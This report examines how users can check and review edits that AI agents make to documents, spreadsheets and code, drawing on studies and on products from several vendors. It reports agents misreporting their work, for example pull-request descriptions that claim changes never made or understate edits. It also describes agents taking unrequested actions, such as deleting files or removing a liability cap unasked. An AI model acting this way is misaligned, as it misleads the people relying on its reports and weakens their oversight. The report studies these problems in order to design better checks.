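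Studies of pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description, are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests and classed 1.7% as having descriptions clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

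That figure is probably too low. The researchers' scoring program checked whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. A description that left out one small edit would pass easily, and the program found only 55% of the descriptions that people had judged clearly inconsistent. The researchers also sorted 432 flawed descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the main problem was that the agent claimed a change it had not made, and in 22.0% the description understated how much had changed.

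### A model that reads both versions

A model that didn't do the work has no plan to rely on, but it has to find the changes, and models have been surprisingly bad at noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to compare a text with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and to list the missing lines. The best model's average score was 71.2% (F1, which penalises both missed lines and false reports), and none scored above 40% on code changes. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and all scored at least 86%.

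Fu and colleagues suspect that the models overlook missing lines because a gap leaves nothing for them to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the scores by 35.7% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for a user trying to find the only sentence an agent deleted. An ordinary diff program finds missing lines almost instantly.

Newer models should do better on this test, but the weakness has not disappeared. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether the model gave the flawed note a lower score. Depending on how the researchers set up the model, it did so for 79–94% of added or altered facts but only 50–63% of omissions, where guessing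 would give 50%.

Rewording the instructions didn't help much, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the correct ones. That detection rate is low, but the model had to compile the list of facts itself, whereas software can supply an exact list of the changes to an edited file.

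Long documents are also difficult for language models. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a car industry standard, each over 100 pages long. Models tended to miss many changes when given a single prompt, so the researchers had them work section by section. Even then, three models together found only 79% of the old sections that corresponded to new ones. For each change, the model also has to quote the old and new text word for word, or state that one of them doesn't exist. Software can then raise a warning if supposedly new text closely resembles something in the old version.

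An earlier project tried questions and answers as a format. Cole, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFQG*, represented a factual change as a question that the two versions answer differently. For the payment clause that an agent put into plainer English, the result might be:

| Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within how many days of receiving an invoice must the Client pay? | 30 | 45 |

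This is much easier to read than a diff with 23 marked words, because it leaves out the rewording. Cole and colleagues preferred questions to paragraphs because a paragraph can make it hard to tell exactly what changed. Their data, taken from Wikipedia passages a year apart, contained 759 question-and-answer pairs and 1,153 examples without a factual change. The best method found 85.5% of the changes, with an F1 of 80.9%.

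The format can miss changes, though, because every answer had to be a noun phrase from the new version. A deleted sentence or a switch from "shall" to "may" could easily go unrecorded. The researchers also skipped nearly three quarters of the candidates, sometimes because they couldn't write a sensible question or weren't sure that anything had changed. Questions therefore seem more useful for displaying changes that a diff has already found than for finding them.

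### A model that reads a computed diff

Giving the model a diff removes the search, but the model can still leave things out. Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024), in *Re3*, tested this on 42 revised research papers with an average of 33 edited sentences each. GPT-4 received the complete list of edits, with the section, the type of edit and its purpose. The researchers then linked each sentence of its summary to the edits it described, and did the same for summaries by trained human annotators:

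| | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | 98.8% | 79.1% |
| Sentences that refer to real edits | 100% | 96.0% |
| Sentences specific enough to link to an edit | 95.6% | 89.8% |
| Average length in words | 346 | 309 |

GPT-4 left out about seven edits per paper, although its prompt included all of them and its summaries were nearly as long as the human ones. It also usually grouped the edits by type, such as additions and deletions, while the annotators followed the order of the paper. Newer models would probably cover more edits, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test.

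The annotators were trained and had been asked for complete summaries. People who write summaries in passing do much worse, as *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) found on Wikipedia, where editors can attach a short comment to each edit. In August 2023, more than 500,000 edits to English articles had no comment. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 100 edits that had comments. Both considered 23% of the comments vague or misleading, and at least one did for 46%, often because the comment mentioned only part of the edit.

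Šakota and colleagues then had models write comments from the diff. For each of 99 edits, three graduate students chose the best and worst of four comments without knowing the source of each. They picked GPT-4's as best most often and as worst least often. A small model trained for the task did about as well as the human editors. In a closer analysis, however, a quarter of the human editors' winning comments covered only part of the edit. Asking users which summary they like is therefore a poor way to check whether it is complete.

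A diff also rarely contains the reason for a change. The two raters thought a model could work out what had changed from the diff in at least 96% of cases, but could work out why in only 8–28%. The agent has an advantage here because it also has the user's instruction and the record of its own work.

A diff can help a model check an edit as well as describe it. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that edits slides and has a second model judge the result. Each slide and each element on it has an identifier that stays the same through every edit. If an identifier appears only in the new version, the element was added, and if it appears only in the old version, the element was deleted. If it appears in both, the software can compare the element's properties. A text box keeps its identifier when it moves, so the software doesn't have to guess from the wording whether it moved.

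The judging model reads the instruction and this diff, gives a score from 0 to 5 and writes a critique, which the agent uses for another attempt. In a blind comparison of finished slides, the judge and the majority of human raters both had a preference in 41 cases, and they agreed on which version followed the instruction better in 80% of them. The comparison didn't measure how well the judge finds unwanted changes. In DELEGATE-52, a model judge often missed small differences between documents, but that judge had no diff to work from.

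Jang and colleagues' diff also has limits. It stops at 200 entries and ignores differences of up to 1% in font sizes and positions. That tolerance is sensible for slides, but in a budget it could hide an error of €288 in a yearly total of €28,800. The data that the software normally compares did not include slide transitions, so the developers had to add them separately. If a slide has no entry in the diff, the agent may have forgotten it or the slide may already have been right, so the judge also gets a description of the original slides.

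### Checking the coverage of a ten-edit contract

The links that Ruan and colleagues made between sentences and edits suggest a way to combine a diff with a description. Suppose Marta Klein, the manager at the cleaning company, tells an agent to renew the contract with Hotel Nordlicht for 2027 at €3,200 a month and tidy up the wording. Software compares the two versions and numbers the edits:

| Edit | Place | Old text | New text |
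|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clause 1 | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 | Clause 3 | €3,000 a month | €3,200 a month |
| 3 | Clause 3 | €36,000 a year | €38,400 a year |
| 4 | Clause 4 | recieve | receive |
| 5 | Clause 5 | premisses | premises |
| 6 | Clause 6 | in the event that | if |
| 7 | Clause 8 | at such time as | when |
| 8 | Clause 9 | liable for damage up to €50,000 | liable for damage |
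| 9 | Clause 10 | three months' notice | one month's notice |
| 10 | Schedule | Windows: monthly | Windows: weekly |

A model gets this list and has to put the numbers of the relevant edits after each sentence it writes:

```
Extended the contract to the end of 2027.             [1]
Raised the fee to €3,200 a month, €38,400 a year.     [2, 3]
Corrected two spelling mistakes.                      [4, 5]
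Simplified the wording of clauses 6, 8 and 9.         [6, 7, 8]
Checked all references between clauses.               [none]
```

The software then removes every number that appears after a sentence from the full list:

```
{1, 2, ..., 10} − {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} = {9, 10}
```

The summary covers eight of the ten edits, about the same share as GPT-4's summaries of the research papers. It leaves out the shorter notice period and the weekly window cleaning, neither of which Klein asked for. The software can list both with their old and new text without a language model.

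The check doesn't catch the problem with edit 8, because the model gave the edit's number but described it as "simplified the wording" when it removed the limit on what the company might have to pay for damage. It would help if the display always showed the exact old and new text when an edit adds, removes or changes an amount, a date or a word such as "not", however the model describes the edit. The software can also compare figures, so if the model had written €3,300, the software would find no such amount in edits 2 and 3.

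A model could also pass the check by writing "Made various improvements" and listing all ten numbers. Sentences in the human summaries of research papers covered an average of 1.74 edits each, so software could reject any sentence that covers more than three or four. It could make an exception when the edits are all of the same simple kind, such as spelling corrections.

Having another model check the links is less dependable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the action log supported 99 of the agents' claims. It accepted 67% of them, while the researchers accepted 36%. The researchers chose the sample to include different verdicts, so these figures are not overall error rates. Fox and colleagues' results suggest asking the model one narrow question about each edit, such as whether any sentence mentions that the €50,000 limit was removed, instead of asking whether the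 summary is complete.

The last sentence in the summary has no number because checking references does not change the contract. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking such claims to the action that verified them. If the agent's log contains no check of the references, the display should mark the sentence as unconfirmed or leave it out.

### What if users read only the sentences?

A user who gets a clear five-sentence summary may never look at the list of changes below it. Some evidence supports this objection. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews, and a study of four engineers who paid less attention as a task went on. Both studies are small and cover programmers, who are used to reading diffs, and office workers may well read them less.

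Gong and colleagues' data are only weak evidence that people notice when a fluent description is wrong. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clearly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. This difference could mean that maintainers compared the descriptions with the code, but some of the flawed descriptions were placeholders, which are easy to spot without reading any code. Also, more than half of the inconsistent pull requests came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those.

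The objection seems largely right, so the display should not depend on users reading to the end. The software can put the missing edits above the model's summary, in short sentences built from the old and new text:

```
NOT IN THE SUMMARY BELOW
  Clause 10: "three months' notice" is now
             "one month's notice"
  Schedule:  "Windows: monthly" is now "Windows: weekly"

AMOUNT REMOVED
  Clause 9:  "liable for damage up to €50,000" is now
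             "liable for damage"

SUMMARY
  Extended the contract to the end of 2027.        [Show]
  Raised the fee to €3,200 a month, €38,400 a year.

[Show]
  Corrected two spelling mistakes.                 [Show]
  Simplified the wording of clauses 6 and 8.       [Show]

[Show all 10 edits]
```

Klein now sees all three unwanted changes even if she stops before the summary. If she wants to know why the notice period changed, the agent can add its reason beside the exact edit, labeled as its own explanation. The agent may have copied the clause from a newer template, and a model working only from the diff would have to guess that.

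This layout works only while the list at the top is short. If the model leaves out 40 edits, the user has to read a raw diff, so the software should return those edits to the model for another attempt before showing the list. For ten short edits, the table of old and new text may be all that Klein needs. The model's sentences are more useful when an agent has rewritten whole paragraphs, but it is also hardest then to tell whether a sentence covers an edit. There seems to be no published study that tests these displays against each other with office users, so it is not known how many users would notice the missing liability limit in each.

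## How have Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI displayed their agents' edits since 2024?

Until late 2025, the AI in an office program mostly wrote in a side panel, and users copied what they wanted into their files. The companies have since let their agents edit files directly, so they need ways to show users what changed. For documents, they have mostly reused tracked changes or suggested edits, which people already know. For spreadsheets, they have tried colours, comments, log sheets, history cards and links. Their documentation covers slides much less.

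Most of the public information comes from the companies, whose documentation describes what a feature should do. Only a few outside testers have described what they saw, and their accounts don't always agree with the companies'.

### Microsoft's move from chat to direct editing

Copilot has been part of Word since 2023. Office Watch's *Microsoft Word Agent Deep Dive*, a tester's account from around December 2025, says users had to copy and paste between the document and the chat. This was tedious, but nothing got into the document unless the user put it there.

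Microsoft's Agent Mode edits the open document itself. Microsoft (2025) gave November 2025 as its release date in Word and promised users a summary of the changes within the document. In Office Watch's tests, each change came with "Keep" and "Undo" buttons. Agent Mode reached Excel on the web in December 2025 and Excel for Windows in January 2026, according to Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's monthly posts.

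Microsoft has renamed the feature several times. Its help pages now call it Edit with Copilot, and the menu option is "Allow editing". In April 2026, Excel gained a switch between that option and "Chat only", with editing on by default for many users. Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* reports that direct editing became the default in Word and PowerPoint too, and that a sidebar in all three programs ticks off each step. It adds that Microsoft was still developing a way to show why Copilot made each change.

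Microsoft also had Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that were separate from Agent Mode. Users selected one in Copilot's chat window to create or edit a file. According to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), Microsoft introduced them in November 2025 and is retiring them by the end of December 2026 because Copilot Chat can now do the same work. Users can still read their old conversations, including what the agents reported about their edits, but can't ask follow-up questions in them.

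### Copilot's tracked changes in Word

Copilot's support for tracked changes reached most Word users between early June and early July 2026. Microsoft (2026) describes the marks as word-level and visible by default. Word-level marks should help when only a number has changed, but not when the model rewrites the whole paragraph. Microsoft's sample prompts include one for tightening a summary "without rewriting entire sentences unless necessary", which suggests users may still have to ask for small edits.

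It isn't clear whether Copilot turns tracking on by itself. The same sample prompt starts by telling it to do so, and Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits* quotes a Microsoft manager saying that Copilot can track changes "when an audit trail is needed". However, Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* states that Copilot can't turn tracking on or off and only follows the current setting. That page is probably out of date, because it also states that Copilot can't add comments, which the June notice contradicts. It is safest for users to turn on tracking themselves before giving the instruction.

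According to the help page, a comment may also disappear if Copilot edits the paragraph it is attached to. Suppose Jonas Weber has written "Ask Harbour Dental before we change this" beside the payment clause in the cleaning company's contract. If Copilot revises the clause and the comment disappears, tracked changes mark the new wording but not the lost comment, so Marta Klein could accept the revision without knowing that Jonas wanted Harbour Dental consulted first.

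Copilot has to show its edits before making them in one situation, when it uses Work IQ (the part of Copilot that draws on a user's emails, meetings and files) in a shared document. It shows a preview in the chat and changes nothing until the user confirms. Microsoft says this prevents users from accidentally sharing sensitive content with collaborators.

Users will also catch some bad edits in the preview, but bad edits don't trigger it. For example, this rule would not require a preview if Copilot cut a notice period from three months to one in a contract that only Klein can open, or if it made the same edit in a shared contract without using Work IQ.

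### Comments under the user's own name

Microsoft's Legal Agent, a preview feature in Word, is available only to organisations that have joined Microsoft's early-access programme and allowed the use of Anthropic's models. In *How to Use the Copilot Legal Agent to Redline Documents in Word*, the software trainer Chris Menard asks it to review a sample nondisclosure agreement. In about a minute, it produces six comments, each with an issue, a risk and replacement wording.

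The comments first appeared in the side panel. Each had buttons to scroll to the relevant clause, apply the comment or dismiss it. Another button at the bottom applied all the remaining comments. When Menard then asked for tracked changes, the agent proposed insertions and deletions that he could apply in the same way.

Once Menard applied a comment, it appeared in the margin under his own name, as if he had typed it. This is reasonable in that he chose to add it, but a colleague who sees six detailed comments from Menard will assume that he studied the agreement closely, when he may have pressed one button for all six. If a comment is wrong, nobody can tell from the document whether he or the agent made the mistake. A label with both names, like the "on behalf of" entries in Workday's log, would avoid this. Menard doesn't mention whose name was on the tracked changes.

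### Excel's colours, cards and links

Microsoft added several displays to Excel during 2026, the first in April. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) describes how Copilot highlights its changes on the grid and puts a green mark on the tabs of the sheets it modified. The marks disappear after Copilot's turn, which keeps the workbook tidy, but users who do something else while Copilot works may come back to a sheet with no marks.

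Microsoft's post describes the highlighting as a way to see changes and doesn't mention a preview. Chris Menard, an outside tester, calls it a preview in *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates* (Chris Menard Training, early May 2026), because a purple background appeared over the cells before Copilot committed the change. But he describes no button for refusing the change, and a preview is only useful if the user can refuse. At most, users seem to get a moment's notice of where the edit will be.

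Menard's test also showed that highlighting can't reveal a missing column, because there are no cells to highlight. He asked Copilot for the difference between invoice and cost in dollars, the same difference as a percentage, and a yellow background on rows where the percentage was at least 16%. Copilot added the yellow background but not the two columns he expected, so he had to ask for them.

In May, Microsoft added a Copilot icon to the Show Changes pane in Excel for the web. The icon marks entries for edits a colleague made with Copilot's help, so readers can tell them from edits the colleague typed. These entries attribute edits better than the Legal Agent's comments did in Menard's test, because they show both the person and the AI's involvement.

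Since July, people using Copilot in Excel have been able to turn AutoSave off and check its edits before colleagues see them. Copilot previously worked only in workbooks with AutoSave on. An earlier version of Microsoft's help page warned that Excel saved Copilot's changes automatically as it ran and that anyone with access could see them, and it advised users to work on a copy of any critical workbook. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* now states that others can see the changes once the user saves them. If the workbook already has unsaved changes, Excel reminds the user to turn AutoSave back on before Copilot starts, to protect that work.

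Since August, users have also been able to ask Copilot about a workbook's history. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests the question "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?" This is safer than relying on an agent's memory of its edits, because the answer draws on Excel's own log. But Copilot can't report edits missing from the log, such as formatting changes. According to Microsoft's August post, Copilot can also help undo specific edits or restore formulas, but the help page recommends version history for reversing several changes.

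The data-cleaning feature that Microsoft released in October is more cautious. Copilot looks for problems such as duplicates, stray spaces and inconsistent dates, explains what it found and proposes corrections. The user selects which ones to apply. Asking first is sensible here because two rows that look like duplicates may be two real orders.

In early November, Copilot's replies in Excel gained links to the parts of the workbook it had changed. Users can jump to new sheets, tables, ranges, charts and shapes, among other things (Microsoft, 2026). Before that, they had to read about a change in the reply and then find it themselves. The links save time, but they are part of Copilot's own account of its work, so an edit the reply doesn't mention presumably has no link. The grouped cards that Microsoft began testing the same month should be a better check, because they come from the Show Changes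 pane.

### Anthropic's highlights, log sheet and tracked changes

Anthropic makes add-ins that put Claude inside Microsoft's programs. The Excel add-in was open only to selected users until January 2026, when Anthropic extended it to all Pro subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude's improved Excel integration to all Pro subscribers* (2026).

According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, Claude highlighted every cell it updated and added explanatory comments. Users could also switch on a log of Claude's actions for each turn, which Claude kept on a separate sheet called "Claude Log".

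Anthropic's current documentation for the add-in doesn't mention the highlighting, comments or log. It still describes how Claude warns users before overwriting existing data and asks for confirmation before a risky operation. The current product page, *Claude for Microsoft 365*, still advertises "highlighted cells in Excel", so the highlighting probably remains. It is less clear whether the comments and log do, so anyone who relies on the log may want to check that Claude still writes it.

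A colleague who opens the workbook can read the log sheet, which is part of the file, but not the chat history, which the add-in stores in the user's browser. But if Klein emails the workbook to a customer, she may also send a list of everything the agent did to the prices. And because Claude writes the log itself, the log can leave things out, as any agent's report can.

According to the product page, it is also true that "nothing goes out or gets saved until you say so". This fits the Outlook add-in, which leaves drafts for the user to send. It may not hold for a budget stored in OneDrive, where AutoSave normally saves edits without asking.

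Claude for Word followed as a test version in April 2026. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude for Word’ With Built-In AI Editing Tools* that its edits appeared as tracked changes. The add-in is now generally available. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude's edits in tracked changes mode still go to Word's normal review pane, and Word's undo command also works.

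However, users have to turn this mode on. If Klein asks for one edit with it on and another with it off, and Word's own tracking is also off, the contract may come back with only the first edit marked. A partly marked file like this makes reviewers overlook the unmarked edits. The April version of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* called the tracked revisions "a clear audit trail", but the current documentation no longer uses that phrase.

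Claude can also work through the comments in a Word document, editing the passage each comment is attached to and replying with a note on what it did. If Weber has asked in a comment whether the payment term should be 30 days, the question, the edit and the explanation are in one place. Few other displays put the request next to the change, although users still have to compare the note with the edit.

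Digital Citizen's *What Is Claude for Word and How It Changes Document Work* reports that tracked changes list "Claude" as their author. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention the name. If this is right, colleagues can tell Claude's edits from the user's at a glance, though they can't tell who asked for them. Users may want to consider the label before sending a contract to another company.

For PowerPoint, the product page describes no equivalent. Its list of ways to review edits covers Word, Excel and Outlook but not slides.

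### Google's private suggestions and preview cards

Google has relied more on approval before an edit takes effect. In October 2025, its AI model, Gemini, became able to make several edits in Google Sheets from one prompt. In one example from Google (2025), it deletes the rows of inactive sales staff, colours the top performers green and adds a notes column.

According to Google's help page, Gemini first shows a card with details of the proposed action and acts only after the user clicks "Apply". An "Undo" button then appears, but it lasts only until the user makes further changes. Someone who applies a deletion, types a number in another cell and then notices a missing row has to recover it another way, such as through the file's version history.

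How much the card helps depends on how detailed it is. In another sample prompt on the help page, the user asks Gemini to delete rows where the notes show that a seller has moved to a new team. Gemini has to interpret every note to find these rows. A card that only repeated the instruction would look fine even if Gemini had misread some of the notes, so the user needs to see which rows Gemini will delete. The help page doesn't specify whether the card lists those rows.

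According to a warning on the same page, when a user inserts a chart that Gemini made, Sheets adds a new tab with the chart and its own data. Like a number typed in place of a formula, the chart doesn't update when the original figures change.

In April 2026, Google extended Gemini in Sheets to building and editing whole spreadsheets. Gemini draws up a plan for the user's approval and then builds the result (Google, 2026). Google also reports that Gemini completed 70.48% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a standard test of spreadsheet editing. That is a good score, but Gemini still failed nearly three tasks in ten, so users can't treat an approved plan as evidence that the finished cells are right. The announcement doesn't describe how Sheets marks the cells Gemini changed.

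In Google Docs, only the user sees Gemini's suggested edits before approving them, as 9to5Google (2026) reported in March and Google (2026) confirmed in April. With ordinary tracked changes in a shared file, colleagues can see the proposed wording too. Keeping suggestions private means colleagues don't have to look at edits the user is still considering, but it also leaves the user alone to catch mistakes before approval. If Gemini drops the invoice condition from a payment clause and Klein approves the edit without noticing, Weber never sees it as a proposal. Google's announcement doesn't mention a label identifying approved text as Gemini's.

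Whose name appears on an edit became more important in July, when Gemini gained the ability to add comments on the user's behalf and draft replies to other people's comments. In one of the sample prompts from Google (2026), the user asks Gemini to confirm in a thread that a product launch has approval for 1 April. Colleagues could act on that reply straight away, so it matters whether they think a person wrote it. The announcement doesn't specify how the comment's author appears.

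Google also lets agents from other companies suggest edits. Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints a September announcement that outside tools can submit edits to a Google document as suggestions for the user to review. In Sheets and Slides, the update covers only comments. An outside agent can therefore propose a new clause in a contract, but in a presentation it has to leave a comment or change the slide directly.

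A smaller update in November may be just as useful. Google Docs can now compare Word files without converting them, so users can check an agent's Word file against the original even if they don't have Word.

### OpenAI's models in Copilot, ChatGPT and Codex

Many office workers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. GPT-6.2 Sol became available in Copilot in Excel in November 2026, and users there can also choose Claude models. Edits made there appear in Microsoft's displays whichever company made the model, so an edit's appearance depends more on the product than on the model. For example, Claude's edits can appear as highlighted cells in Anthropic's add-in and as entries with a Copilot icon in Excel's history.

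In October 2024, OpenAI added a writing window called canvas to ChatGPT. The user and the model worked on the same text there, and a back button restored earlier versions. This suited a draft that existed only in ChatGPT, but most contracts and budgets are already in shared Word or Excel files.

Codex can edit Word and Excel files itself, but if it works outside those programs, its changes are marked in the file only if Codex adds the marks. In Wu and Wu's tests, Codex made hidden sheets visible, and users would be unlikely to find changes like this without comparing the file with the earlier version.

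### The displays side by side

The table covers the main displays up to early December 2026. The Codex row follows from how the file formats work. The other entries come from the companies' documentation unless they name a tester or reviewer. "Not stated" means the company's description of the feature doesn't cover the point.

| Product | Date | Shown before or after applying | Unit shown | Name on the edits | How to undo |
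|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word, with tracking on | June 2026 | After, as tracked changes | Words | Not stated | Reject the change, undo, or restore an earlier version |
| Copilot in Word, shared document with Work IQ | 2026 | Before, in the chat | Suggested changes | Not stated | Decline the preview; afterwards, undo or restore an earlier version |
| Legal Agent in Word | 2026 | Before, in the side panel (Chris Menard Training) | One comment or edit to a clause | The user's, for comments (Chris Menard Training) | Dismiss the suggestion; afterwards, reject the tracked change |
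| Copilot in Excel | April to November 2026 | During and after; Chris Menard Training saw highlights beforehand | Cells, ranges, sheets and objects | The user's, with a Copilot icon on the web | Undo or restore an earlier version |
| Claude for Excel | January 2026 | After, with a warning before overwriting data | Cells | Not stated | Excel's undo |
| Claude for Word, in tracked changes mode | April 2026 | After, as tracked changes | Inserted and deleted text | "Claude" (Digital Citizen) | Reject the change or use Word's undo |
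| Gemini in Sheets, actions from a prompt | October 2025 | Before, on a card | One action | Not stated | "Undo" button, until the next change |
| Gemini in Sheets, whole spreadsheets | April 2026 | A plan before; display afterwards not stated | Plan for the task | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini in Docs | March 2026 | Before, visible only to the user | Suggested edits | Not stated | Decline the suggestion |
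| Codex, editing files from outside Office | 2026 | After, in the finished file | Whole file, unless Codex adds marks | Whatever name Codex enters, if any | Go back to a saved copy |

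## Should an agent ask before it changes something, or change it and report?

Gemini's preview cards in Google Sheets use a propose-and-accept design, in which changes take effect only after the user approves them. Copilot in Excel uses apply-then-report, in which the agent makes the changes first, then shows them and offers to undo them. Each design protects the user well against only some mistakes.

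### Four designs

Suppose Marta Klein tells an agent to revise a contract in a folder she shares with Jonas Weber. She then leaves to visit a customer and doesn't look at the contract again until the evening. What Weber finds in the afternoon depends on the design:

| Design | State of the file while Klein decides | What Weber sees | If Klein does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview before applying | Unchanged; the new version exists only in the agent's window | The old contract | The contract stays as it was, and the task stays undone |
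| Suggestions accepted one by one | Old and new wording side by side, with marks | The marks, unless the program keeps them private | The suggestions stay open |
| Immediate change with keep or undo | Already changed | The new contract, which may look final | The changes stand |
| Pause after each step | Changed as far as the last finished step | A half-revised contract | The agent waits, and the contract stays half revised |

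A preview can go out of date. If Weber edits the payment clause at three o'clock, the version Klein approves in the evening no longer matches the file, and applying it could erase his edit. The software has to check the file again after she approves and show her a new preview if anything has changed.

Suggestions work well in text because a paragraph can show the old and new wording together, but a spreadsheet cell can hold only one formula, and the totals are calculated from it. Accepting suggestions separately can also leave a document inconsistent, for example if Klein accepts a new monthly fee but overlooks the matching change to the yearly fee.

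Pausing after each step, as PISTA does in spreadsheets, lets the user correct the agent early. But if Klein leaves after step two of five, Weber may send out a contract with the new fee and the old dates.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond to an approval prompt, and that the prompt make this clear. When an agent makes changes first and reports them afterward, silence counts as consent, so a user who forgets to review the changes has accepted them all.

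### The case for asking first

The strongest argument for asking is that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Another is that people won't let an agent near their best work if they think it might ruin it. For *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who often make presentations with AI tools. Four said they feared irreversible damage. "I don't trust it with a finished deck," said a management consultant, who worried about a chart that had taken two hours to adjust. Three people had already had to rebuild something from scratch after an AI edit broke it, in one case a linked chart, so they used AI for drafts and minor edits and kept it away from finished slides.

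ECHO, a slide editor built by researchers, shows a plan and changes nothing until the user confirms it. In a test with 14 people, average frustration scores were 48.3 out of 100 with ECHO and 78.5 with PowerPoint and ChatGPT in separate windows. It is unclear how much of this difference came from asking first, because ECHO also let people click on the element they wanted to change and spared them copying and pasting between windows. A fairer test would compare ECHO with a version of the same editor that makes its changes immediately.

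Participants confirmed about four in five plans but still used undo an average of 1.7 times per task, typically because an element ended up in a slightly different place than they expected. A plan such as "move the title above the image" can be exactly what the user wants and still produce a bad slide, so a preview of a layout change should show the finished page.

### Approval without reading

Asking first works only if people read what they approve. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that opens a dialog before any AI edit takes effect, with the original text on the left and the marked changes on the right. The user can revise the proposal before accepting it. Twelve people tried the tool alongside Google Docs with Gemini. They rated their control over edits higher with TreeWriter (5.0 against 3.75 out of 7), but many said they often accepted suggestions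 without close inspection. The study doesn't report how many bad edits people accepted, but it suggests that a confirmation dialog can make people feel in control without making them check.

Asking users to approve each change separately doesn't solve this either. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who decided on each suggestion separately accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. About 31% of them accepted all eight, compared with 32% in a group that had an accept-all option. Those who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds, compared with two minutes for the rest.

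Office agents also ask about actions, such as deleting a file or buying something. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that nobody had requested. The 34 people whose approval was needed for every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Some approvals were understandable. For example, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which might be useful. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. People may have been more relaxed because no real accounts were at stake.

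Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, they set 114 to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They got about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups are not strictly comparable, because assignment wasn't fully random and this group saw only the actions their own rules required the agent to ask about. Still, fewer prompts didn't guarantee more careful answers.

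The largest figures come from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among their normal prompts. Only 13.6% blocked it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without habit or fatigue.

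Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent had blanket approval to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command instead of its effect on the files, so reading it would not have helped much.

### Why people skip the check

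*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it, an alternative to the explanation that they trust AI too much. In five studies of this idea, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the AI's route, so a wrong answer showed up as a line through a wall.

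In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit without help was hard work, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

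A simplified version of this account is that checking is worthwhile when:

```
chance of a bad change × cost of missing it > effort of checking
```

Suppose one edit in 50 is bad and takes ten minutes to repair if Klein misses it. Skipping the check then adds an average of 12 seconds of repair time per edit, so a five-second look is worthwhile and a 30-second one isn't. If a missed error takes four hours to repair, she should be willing to spend almost five minutes checking each edit. If the agent improves and only one edit in 500 is bad, a ten-minute repair justifies a check of only about a second.

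So a user who clicks "Approve" without reading may be behaving sensibly, given how risky she believes the edits are. But a run of clean edits, like those before the severe losses in DELEGATE-52, can easily lead people to underestimate the risk.

### Making people think first

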